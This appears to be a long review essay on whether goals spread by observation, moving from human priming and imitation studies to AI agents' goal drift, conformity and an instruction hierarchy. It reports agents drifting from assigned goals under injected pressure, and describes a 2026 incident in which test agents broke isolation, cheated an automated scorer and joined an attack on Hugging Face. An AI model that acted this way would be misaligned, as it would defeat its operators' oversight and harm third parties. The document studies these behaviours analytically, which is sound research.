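The simplest way to give someone a goal is to tell them what to aim for. Shanks and Vadillo compared the field studies of goal priming with a meta-analysis of explicit goal setting, which drew on far more evidence and found a modest effect. People do take over a goal set this way, but they know what it is and who set it.

Role models are closer to goal contagion because nobody has to tell anyone what to do. In an experiment that Catherine Porter and Danila Serra published in 2020, two women who had studied economics at an American university returned to speak briefly about their careers to some introductory classes. The talks made female students in those classes about eight percentage points more likely to major in economics.

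However, the students heard directly what an economics degree could lead to, from speakers chosen because students might identify with them, so the talk was not an incidental exposure. Many of the students presumably already wanted an interesting, well-paid career and learned of a new way to get one. Any of them could have explained afterwards what had changed her mind. The result comes from one university, so the evidence is weaker than it is for explicit goals.

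### What young children copy

Toddlers seem to provide the best evidence that people take over goals. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart. Some children first saw an adult pull it apart. Others saw the adult try three times and fail because one hand slipped off the end each time. Control children either saw nobody handle the objects or saw the adult do something unrelated with them.

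Each group had ten children, and each child had 20 seconds with each object. Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the act in 80% of trials, about as often as those who had seen it completed (76%). The two control groups completed it in 24% and 20% of trials. Meltzoff concluded that the children had inferred what the adult was trying to do. Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello (1999) found the same result in 18-month-olds but not in 12-month-olds.

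But toddlers might do this without thinking about anyone's intentions, because a failed attempt also shows which parts of an object belong together. Huang, Heyes and Charman tested this in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002). Some toddlers saw the object only before and after the act, while a screen hid what the adult did. Others saw the adult hold the relevant parts close together. Within 20 seconds, both groups completed the act about as often as toddlers who had watched the failed attempts.

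Huang and colleagues also recorded what each toddler did first. Toddlers who had seen the whole act usually began by copying it. Those who had seen failed attempts were less likely to start with the completed act, and did no better on this measure than toddlers who had seen only the before and after states or the parts close together. This suggests many of them discovered the solution while playing with the object.

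Meltzoff had another argument for intentions, from an experiment in which a machine with pincers made the same slipping movements on the dumbbell. Only 10% of the children who watched the machine pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. If the movements alone suggested the solution, the machine should have worked nearly as well. But in the first experiment, 6 of the 20 control children (30%) had pulled the dumbbell apart without seeing anyone try, so watching the machine may have discouraged children. The experiment is some evidence that toddlers treat people differently from machines, but it doesn't settle whether they infer a goal.

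#### Odd actions and useless steps

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds copy selectively. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. If her hands were free, 69% of the infants used their foreheads too, but if she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did. The researchers proposed that infants expect people to act sensibly, and so assume that an adult with free hands has a reason for using her head, while one whose hands are busy has no choice.

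Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the blanket simply distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable the blanket and other surroundings were, they got the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) reports no sign of selective copying. Ten of 20 infants used their heads when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 did when the hands were visible, but these groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The study did confirm that infants copy the odd action, since no infant in the baseline group used their head.

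The alternative explanations are also disputed. Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy an action if their own posture resembles the adult's and the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that those results could be explained in other ways. Norbert Zmyj also helped propose the distraction account, so his criticism of Paulus's explanation was not an endorsement of rational imitation.

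Children also copy actions that achieve nothing. In one of Meltzoff's control groups, the adult did pointless things, such as sliding a stick across a box without pressing its button, and nine of the ten children copied at least one of these actions. Huang and colleagues, however, found that toddlers were reluctant to copy actions that did not suit the object. The evidence is clearer for older children. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. The children copied these steps even when the box was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing, while young chimpanzees tended to leave them out. This is almost the reverse of goal contagion, since the children copied means that the goal didn't require.

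#### Larger tests with infants

The larger tests have mostly been of related claims about infants, not of failed attempts or selective copying, but they are still a reason for caution. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024) describes a replication attempt in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the analysis. About 49% chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. This doesn't refute goal inference, because infants might understand the climber's goal and still not care who helps. It does show that a famous finding from small infant studies can fail to replicate.

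Another well-known claim was that two-year-olds look in advance at the place where a person with a mistaken belief will search. Two of the original researchers joined a preregistered replication with 160 children, which found no evidence that the children anticipated the person's action.

It is still unclear whether newborns imitate. *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 effects from 33 groups of newborns and found an average of d = 0.68. The results varied widely, and none of the 13 features of the methods it tested explained the variation, but the researchers' affiliations were related to it. This resembles social priming, where only teams that included an original author replicated the effects. Some laboratories may use better methods that nobody has identified, or the apparent imitation may be a product of flexible analysis.

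### What the reliable effects have in common

The effects with the best replication records share several features, though no one has tested these systematically. People usually see or hear the person they copy directly, at a moment when they can respond. Their response is close to what they observed, such as lifting the same finger, naming the same line or playing with the same doll. In the farm experiment, by contrast, students read about agricultural work and were expected to click on boxes faster.

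Most of these situations also give people a reason to follow others. Other people's answers may be correct, disagreeing may be embarrassing, and a role model may show that a career is worth having. Automatic imitation is an exception, since copying the hand would often make Anna lift the wrong finger. This may be why the effect lasts for a fraction of a second and seldom changes which finger people lift.

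Similarity alone isn't enough. In experiments by Brohmer and colleagues, people who watched films about helping were no more helpful afterwards. The films gave them no new information about whether the student needed help, and nobody was checking whether they followed the example. In the hotel towel studies, even a relevant message with a reason to follow it sometimes worked no better than an ordinary request.

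Copying is also easy to detect in these studies, because hardly anyone misjudges Asch's lines when alone or switches on a lamp with their forehead without seeing someone else do it. An influence on clicking speed or word-search scores is much harder to detect.

None of these findings shows that a brief, incidental exposure can give someone a new goal. To show that, researchers would have to find people who did not already have the goal, expose them to it without presenting it as relevant, and then see them pursue it by means they had not observed. Explicit goals and role models can change what people pursue, but the goal is presented openly. Goals people already have can explain conformity. Meltzoff's toddlers may have inferred what the adult wanted, but they were handed the same object a moment later and did what the adult had been trying to do with it.

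Research on imitation also weakens a test that Aarts and colleagues proposed for an adopted goal, whether the effect survives a delay. Meltzoff reported in 1988 that 14-month-olds copy unusual actions a week after seeing them. Seeing the object again could have reminded the infants of what the adult did, so they need not have been pursuing a goal all week. An effect that survives a delay is therefore convincing evidence of an adopted goal only if memory of the observed action would not be enough to produce the later behaviour.

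## How an AI agent comes to act on a goal it reads or observes

An AI agent can come to act on a goal nobody assigned to it through steps that resemble those in the theory of goal contagion. Suppose a company tells an agent to buy office paper as cheaply as possible. While looking for suppliers, the agent opens last year's purchasing log, which shows that an employee repeatedly paid extra for recycled paper. The log contains no instruction to do the same. If the agent then buys recycled paper, it may have adopted the goal of reducing waste, copied the earlier purchases, or taken them as evidence of what the company wants.

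### The log enters the context

Opening the log corresponds to exposure, as when Anna hears about Johan's month on the farm. Anna soon stops thinking about the story, but the log stays in the agent's context word for word unless the surrounding software shortens or summarises older text to save space. The model works from the whole context at every step. If the agent buys recycled paper fifty steps later, this is no sign that it has adopted a goal, because the log can still influence it directly. The delay that Aarts and colleagues used to distinguish a goal from an active idea therefore can't distinguish them here.

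The assigned goal also stays in the context, usually at the top, but it might lose influence as more text follows it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), using the stock-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later adapted. Agents that spent longer on a temporary goal of profit were worse at switching to their main goal of lowering emissions. The researchers then replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word), and drift was much lower, except on one measure for one model. The content of the intervening text evidently matters more than its length. This result comes from four models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

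### The model represents the goal

In people, the next steps are inferring the goal and activating it. An agent can copy the purchases in the log without doing anything like either. But to act on the goal behind those purchases, for instance by also choosing refillable pens, the model has to represent that goal in some form.

Researchers can look for such representations with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from the numbers a model computes while processing text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from 2025, as it moved through a grid towards a target square. The probe predicted roughly where the target was, and even on the largest grids, 15 squares by 15, its top prediction was on average less than two steps away.

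This shows that the model represented the assigned target stated in its prompt, not that a model would infer an unstated goal from a purchasing log. Like the word-recognition tests psychologists use, probes can detect that information is present but not what it is used for. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the target was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts. Only replacing it in all the layers at once could change the move.

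The probes also suggest that an agent might appear to pursue another goal when it has only misread its surroundings. On average, about 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe decoded. Similarly, an agent that buys expensive paper may have misread the prices.

### Goal or habit: the useless key

The same study tested whether an object that looks like a goal can distract the agent from its real goal. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent always fetched the key needed to open it. The researchers then removed the door and left the key.

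The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It kept to a shortest route to the target in 97% of its moves, and three-quarters of the other moves went towards the key. Many of those moves could have gone towards the key by chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67% of runs, but it might have preferred that route anyway, and the study doesn't report how often the agent took it when there was no key. The agent reached the target slightly less often with the key present (71% compared with 76%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

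If the agent had adopted the goal of getting the key, we would expect it to go out of its way for the key and to find another path if a wall blocked the first. Picking up a key in one run out of six looks more like a habit. An even simpler explanation than an association learned from games is the prompt, which still contained the statement that keys open doors and, under the heading "Important", an instruction to pick up the key before opening one. An agent that follows this instruction where it doesn't apply has made a mistake about how to reach its goal, but the goal itself may not have changed.

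Bargh's auto-motive model is a closer human counterpart than goal contagion, because it also involves a familiar cue triggering what usually accompanies it. But a person forms such links by pursuing goals, whereas the language model would have learned them from other people's writing. The researchers tested the key only on GPT-OSS-20B, so the effect may not occur in larger or newer models.

### The implied goal competes with the assigned one

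In people, whether an active goal becomes an adopted one is supposed to depend on what the person already wants. An AI agent doesn't have to lack something or be in a particular mood to act on a goal it reads or observes, such as buying recycled paper. Whether it does so depends on how its training and prompt lead it to weigh the different parts of its context.

Training can also lead an agent to treat a written goal as an instruction when a human reader would not. If Anna finds a memo telling the purchasing department to choose recycled paper, she knows it isn't addressed to her. Developers train language models to carry out written requests, so an agent that merely opens the same memo may follow it. To limit this, developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt (the developer's or operator's standing instructions) outranks the user's messages, and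 both outrank documents.

Menon and colleagues tested models with a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user message.

The original trading experiments by Arike and colleagues come closer to an implied goal, because the news and emails never directly told the agent to change its goal. Under pressure, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profit drifted far from it. The share of the budget they put into profitable stocks was 51 to 93 percentage points lower than in runs without pressure, depending on the model. When the goals were reversed and the pressure was towards profit, the drop was 25 to 37 points. A longer prompt that described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in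 every model.

This sensitivity to wording suggests that some of the drift came from a reasonable reading of the situation. A human fund manager who received repeated complaints from pension trustees might conclude that the owners' priorities had changed. An agent told only to maximise profit may likewise be revising its estimate of what the fund wants, and the longer prompt rules out that reading. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when told only to maximise profit, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they lost track of their goal.

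While designing their experiments, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. An email explaining how the agent could help pensioners had more effect than a blunt demand. This informal observation suggests a rough parallel with people, who take up a goal only if it already seems good to them, though a goal's value to a model would come from training rather than from needs and experience.

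### Taking over a drifted run

Menon and colleagues repeated these experiments between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that direct pressure no longer worked on most models. They tested GPT-4o-mini and five newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it acts.

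The drift score measures how the fund's money is split between profitable and low-emission stocks at each step. It equals 0.5 minus half the result of subtracting the low-emission share from the profitable share. The score is 0 when all the money is in profitable stocks and 1 when it is all in low-emission stocks. A fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones scores 0.2. Idle money counts as partial drift, so a fund that invests nothing scores 0.5.

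Menon and colleagues gave the new model the run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure. They also tried a version in which the system prompt told the agent to cut emissions below a threshold and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the emissions phase, which lasted 16 or 32 steps, and ten more steps in which it should have been pursuing profit. The new model then took over for ten steps. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while it was under pressure from messages and reported deaths to treat the sickest first.

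| What the newer models were given | Which ones consistently kept or returned to the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| Trading: 30 steps of direct pressure | All of them |
| Trading: GPT-4o-mini's drifted run under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Trading: GPT-4o-mini's run with a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning |
| Trading: GPT-4o-mini's run with a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 |
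| Emergency room: GPT-4o-mini's run under pressure | All except Qwen3-235B |
| Emergency room: GPT-4o-mini's run with a temporary goal | All except Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash |

GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered in every version. For the others, an earlier agent's record usually caused more drift than direct pressure did, at least in the trading simulation. This pattern partly reversed in the emergency room, where two of the newer versions, Gemini-2.5-Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, drifted under direct pressure. A model may also favour treating the sickest patients first regardless of the messages, so drift in the emergency room is weak evidence that it took the goal from its context.

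A nonzero score doesn't always mean that a model adopted the other goal. After the 32-step temporary phase, most models correctly identified profit as their goal and put all their new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this failure as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget. But an agent that buys only profitable stocks is hardly trying to lower emissions. In a run without an inherited record, Qwen3-235B wrote that two low-emission stocks were prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. The earlier models that Arike and colleagues tested also drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them.

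The wording of the prompt mattered here too. Menon and colleagues had added a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments. After taking over the drifted run, GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to profit when the prompt included this sentence, but struggled to when it didn't. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with the sentence, so ambiguity in the prompt can't explain all of their drift.

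The clearest apparent case of goal adoption is Qwen3-235B. After taking over the drifted run, it described one of the low-emission stocks as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy". But GPT-4o-mini had been writing in a similar style, so Qwen3-235B may only have continued the style of the record.

Menon and colleagues ran each trading condition ten times, but every takeover under pressure started from the same GPT-4o-mini run. A different drifted run might have been easier or harder to resist. The results also may not hold for newer models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

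### Why this resembles continuing one's own work

The new model received GPT-4o-mini's reasoning and trades as the earlier part of its own run. The system prompt describes a single portfolio manager, called Fortuna AI, and mentions no predecessor, so the word "inherited" is misleading if it suggests a new employee reading a colleague's files. Suppose Anna lost her memory overnight and found a diary in her own handwriting about a month of farm work. She might well go back to the farm, and nobody would say she had caught the goal from someone else. The agent has even less basis than Anna for doubting the record, because it has no memory outside the context that could contradict it.

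The new model also took over the portfolio, so it had to undo earlier decisions to return to its goal. Most models fell short at this after the long temporary phase. If the model had only watched another manager buy low-emission stocks, its own holdings would not have changed, and it could have kept buying profitable ones.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on a record of their own actions. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so with reasoning turned on. Qwen3-235B therefore continued earlier behaviour whether or not that behaviour was its own. But Gemini-2.5-Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift and readily abandoned its own earlier goal,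 so a tendency to continue earlier behaviour can't fully explain the results.

Arike and colleagues had already found signs of simple continuation in the 2024 models. They replaced everything the agent had said and done during the temporary phase with a sentence of random characters. The more of these sentences the context contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. Random characters don't imply any goal for the agents to infer or adopt, so they probably disrupted the agents' behaviour by giving them a pattern to repeat. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to be affected most here, but most of these correlations were not significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

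They also let two models continue each other's runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of its own, but it bought some when it continued from GPT-4o mini's steps. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better after Claude's steps than after its own. But most of the individual differences were not significant, and each model still behaved more like itself than like the other. A good record may help because it contains reminders of the assigned goal as well as examples to copy.

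These results are most relevant to the paper-buying agent if it takes over a half-finished order from another agent. They are less relevant when it reads the employee's log, which it can recognise as a record of someone else's purchases.

### The action becomes part of the input

In the human theory, the chain ends with behaviour, such as Anna taking the shift. She will remember taking it, and that may affect what she does next, but the agent's action feeds back much more directly. Its order for recycled paper goes into the context, along with any reasons it wrote down. At the next purchase, the model can draw on both the employee's choices and its own, and after ten purchases, its own choices may influence it more than the employee's.

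An agent's surroundings can add to this. In both trading studies, agents that drifted began to receive messages praising the new direction. An agent that had drifted once therefore had both a precedent in its own record and apparent approval from outside, and the experiments don't separate the two influences.

Many agents can also save notes for later runs, which otherwise start with a fresh context. If the agent writes "we use recycled paper", the next run will receive the conclusion without the log it came from. One employee's preference may then look like company policy. A diary could mislead a person in the same way, but people usually remember something about why they wrote an entry. The trading experiments passed on whole records rather than notes, so we can't learn from them how often this happens.

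### When the other agents agree

Agents increasingly work in groups, and messages from other agents enter an agent's context just as the log does. Experiments on conformity have mostly tested whether models adopt a group's answers or beliefs, not its goals. They are still useful because a model that adopts a group's answers or beliefs only under certain conditions may adopt its goals selectively too.

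Models are often less swayed by a unanimous wrong answer than people are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials on average, and in 6.7% when asked to reason first. One outlier, Llama-3.2-3B, raised the average by conforming in 41% of trials, while no other model exceeded 17%.

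Labels affected these rates even when they carried no information. Conformity rose to 16.4% when the prompt assigned the model and the other participants to "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when the others belonged to "Group Green". People show a similar tendency to follow their own group, but they find it much easier to resist a majority when one other person gives the right answer. For the models, a correct answer from a member of the majority's group made no difference, and conformity increased if the majority shared the model's label and the dissenter didn't. These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

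In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested much newer models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to see which words it produced on its own. Then they offered it a choice of words, first without showing it anyone else's answers and then with the supposed answers of up to ten participants, all favoring the word the model had chosen less often.

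If the model had sometimes produced the word itself, one participant raised the word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. If the model had never produced the word, but the word was close in meaning to the model's top answer, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. When the word would have given the sentence a largely different meaning, the participants had almost no effect on any of the six models.

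These models followed the group when several answers were acceptable and they had little reason to resist. If goals work the same way, the paper-buying agent would be easily swayed when choosing between two similarly priced suppliers, but much less easily swayed towards a purchase that clearly conflicts with its instructions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They didn't test this, and choosing between near-synonyms is very different from choosing a goal.

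Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar dependence on plausibility in two much smaller and older models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. They told Qwen that some of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and measured how likely it was to accept the forecast too. Qwen was more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast once three expert peers had accepted it, but with unreliable peers this took more than nine. A sentence in the prompt describing the agent's character mattered even more. Agents described as trusting could accept a forecast after one endorsement, and those described as sceptical never did. An operator can therefore use one sentence to give an agent a disposition that in people comes from temperament and experience.

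Banerjee and Moghaddas also connected 30 agents in a simulated network and added some that always believed the forecast. Once the whole group believed it, the belief survived even after these permanent believers were removed, because each agent was surrounded by others that accepted it. The effect was strongest for implausible forecasts, which were hard to establish but almost as hard to dislodge as plausible ones. They did not test larger models, which may be harder to persuade in the first place.

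#### Going along without being convinced

An agent can repeat a group's view without adopting it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models by giving agents a private opinion and then placing them in a group conversation where others seemed to disagree. When the researchers removed the parts of the prompt that might encourage conformity, such as the aim of fitting in, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Kimi models still conformed more than 83% of the time. Those agents had only their private opinion and the conversation, so an instruction to fit in can't explain their behaviour.

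*Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly models that had given in to a majority still represented their original premise internally. In Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in only 8% of the time, this representation was at least as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them. It was between a third and a half as strong in a Gemma model and Qwen3.6-27B, and had almost vanished in a Llama model that gave in 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, partly because mentioning an alternative weakened the representation about as much as giving in did in two of the four models. Still, in at least some models, the answer can differ from what the model represents internally, so a conforming answer is poor evidence that a belief has changed. Similarly, an action that happens to serve another agent's goal is poor evidence that the agent acting has adopted that goal.

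### Seven hundred agents in one attack

An incident in July 2026 looks at first like large-scale goal contagion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents in the test included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased internal model.

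Copies of one model can act alike without influencing one another, because they share the same training and may receive nearly the same context. Suppose a model that faces an impossible task tries to cheat in 60% of runs. A thousand copies that never communicate will then produce about 600 attempts to cheat. If 700 people from different backgrounds joined the same attack, we would assume that they had influenced one another, but we can't assume this about copies of one model.

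A common cause of this kind explains part of what happened. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and METR reports that agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered one another. They had evidently each arrived at the goal of fooling the automated scorer on their own. The messages then spread methods and plans, and some agents assigned work to others. In goal contagion, an observer adopts another's goal and pursues it by different means, but many of these agents already had the goal and copied the methods. An agent that accepted an assignment was also responding to a request, which is closer to obedience than to contagion.

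Direct influence between agents still mattered a lot. The attack grew out of joint projects in which the agents did things that, according to METR, none could have done alone. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Working alone, many of the 700 agents would probably still have tried to cheat, but few would have ended up attacking Hugging Face.

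## How much a finding about people can say about an AI agent

If we expect an agent to catch a goal from a purchasing log because people catch goals from stories, we are arguing by analogy. This assumes that people show the effect and that agents resemble people in the relevant respect. The failed replications weaken the first assumption. The second would need a defence even if every human experiment had replicated, because agents resemble people in some ways but differ from them in many others.

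### What makes a resemblance relevant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy: two things are alike in certain known ways, and one has a further feature, so the other has that feature or a similar one. Many bad arguments fit this form. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is the same length as", among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think lines of the same length do.

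Inferring something about one case from another therefore takes more than a number of similarities. Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature we want to infer, and that the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

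Her conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, requires only some clear connection, in the familiar case, between the similarities and the inferred feature, and no known difference that would prevent the same connection in the new case.

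The later experiments on goal contagion found no reliable link in people between seeing someone pursue a goal and pursuing it oneself, so they give no reliable effect to extend to AI agents. If there were such an effect, and Custers and Aarts were right about how it happens, the relevant similarities between people and an agent would be existing desires, learned habits and something that works like a reward signal. The agent's fluent conversation would be irrelevant.

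An analogy that is too weak to make a conclusion probable can still make it worth investigating, a distinction the encyclopedia entry draws. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve in a way previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. The resemblance was a good reason to test the compound, but not enough to justify prescribing it.

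### An AI safety paper that starts from human priming

*The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026), a paper from an AI safety conference in Oxford, makes the weaker kind of argument explicitly. It cites human priming research, including the slow-walking experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, and concludes that such studies "support the rationale for exploring similar effects in artificial systems". Ong then tested vision-language models for these effects.

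He showed six models that accept images and text a picture of kind or aggressive behaviour, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. There were 30 pictures of each type, and each model made 200 choices per picture. Five of the six models betrayed more often after the aggressive pictures. The betrayal rate rose from 30% to 38% in Qwen 2.5 VL and from about 2% to 7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but didn't change in LLaMA-3.2.

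This effect may not be goal priming. Pixtral-12B betrayed its partner in 37% of rounds without a picture, 63% with a kind picture and 73% with an aggressive one. If the kind pictures had given it a goal of being kind, it should have betrayed less often than with no picture. Ong suggests that images may distract some models. When he asked the three open models to reason before choosing, the gap in betrayal rates between kind and aggressive pictures almost vanished in Pixtral-12B and shrank by about three-quarters in Qwen 2.5 VL.

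The slow-walking experiment in people, which gave Ong the idea for his experiment on models, did not replicate. His experiment was still worth running, and the failed replication has no bearing on what he measured.

Researchers can also describe a resemblance without implying a shared cause. In psycholinguistics, priming means that encountering a word or construction temporarily activates it in a person's mind, making them more likely to use it. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) studies a similar change in language models' sentences but calls it "adaptation", which, unlike "goal contagion", does not imply a particular mechanism.

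### Why human findings might carry over

The best argument for transfer is that agents could learn the effect from human writing, even if they don't share the human mechanism. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text describes what people want and what they do next. If hearing about Johan's month on the farm really made people like Anna look for paid work, diaries, novels and forum posts might contain traces of this. Learning the pattern would help a model predict the text, and the model could then reproduce the pattern without having any needs of its own. This would answer Hesse's objection about causes, because the training text would causally connect the model's behaviour to human behaviour.

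Models often respond to psychology experiments much as people do. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 the materials from 156 experiments published in leading psychology and management journals. Participants in these experiments read a scenario and answered questions about it. The researchers collected one model response for each participant in the original study, and counted an effect as reproduced if the result was significant and in the same direction. GPT-4 reproduced 73% of the significant main effects, DeepSeek 76% and Claude 81%.

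Larger effects in people also tend to go with larger effects in models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, compares these results with those of Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who had a model predict the effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. Human and model effects correlated at roughly 0.5 in the first collection and 0.85 in the second, and the models overestimated the size of the effects in both.

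This argument works best for patterns that people write about. People are unlikely to write about their own goal contagion, because they supposedly don't notice it, and in the farm experiment it amounted to a few seconds' difference in how fast students clicked on boxes. But writers do record what they believe about people, and many believe that ambition or greed is catching. A model could therefore learn to portray goal contagion even if it never happens in people. Its behavior would then reflect popular beliefs about psychology and be a bad guide to how people actually behave.

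The high success rates that Cui and colleagues report, though based on many results, are not direct evidence about goal priming, because their set of studies leaves it out. They excluded experiments that primed a motivation, an emotion or a thought, experiments that observed behaviour, and experiments on groups, because they considered all of these unsuitable for a system that cannot act physically or draw on personal experience.

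### Why they might not

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models simulate language and can complement human participants but not replace them. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes repeating a human study with AI agents as a translation between "fundamentally different kinds of subjects". For findings about goals, the most important differences between people and AI agents are in what causes the behaviour, how memory works and what training rewards.

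In the human theory, goal contagion depends on what the observer already wants. If being short of money makes students respond to the farm story, an agent has no obvious equivalent need for a researcher to vary. The researcher could write "you are short of money" in the prompt, but the agent might then pursue money because the prompt, rather than the story, gave it that goal.

Agents also differ from people in memory and training. A purchasing log stays in an agent's context, and developers reward models for carrying out written requests. These differences could make an agent act on a goal it reads even if no person would. Showing that agents are unlike people therefore removes a reason to expect the effect in agents, but it isn't evidence that the effect is absent.

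*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also offers direct evidence that models respond differently from people. It reports that models do not react as people do when a researcher changes a few words in a way that alters the meaning, and that different models can give quite different answers. It argues that models fail as simulators when a scenario goes too far beyond their training data. A model may therefore match people on the original wording of an experiment but differ from them once the wording changes. This counts against the argument from training on human text, which assumes that the model has learned what people do and not just how familiar scenarios end.

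### Published effects, true effects or neither

Effects that failed in large replications can help distinguish a model that reproduces human psychology from one that has merely absorbed the psychological literature. The first should show only the effects that are real in people, while the second should also show the false positives.

Many Labs 2 repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, ran 14 of its studies about 1,000 times each on a version of GPT-3.5, with preregistered analyses. They could analyse only eight of the 14. The table gives the effect sizes as d, except in the two rows marked q, which measures the difference between two correlations.

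| Claimed effect | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Held up in Many Labs 2* | | | |
| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
| People overestimate how many others would handle a traffic ticket as they would | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Tempting fate makes a bad outcome seem likelier | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
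| *Failed in Many Labs 2* | | | |
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people more willing to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| The same parent is likelier both to win and to lose custody, depending on the question | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |
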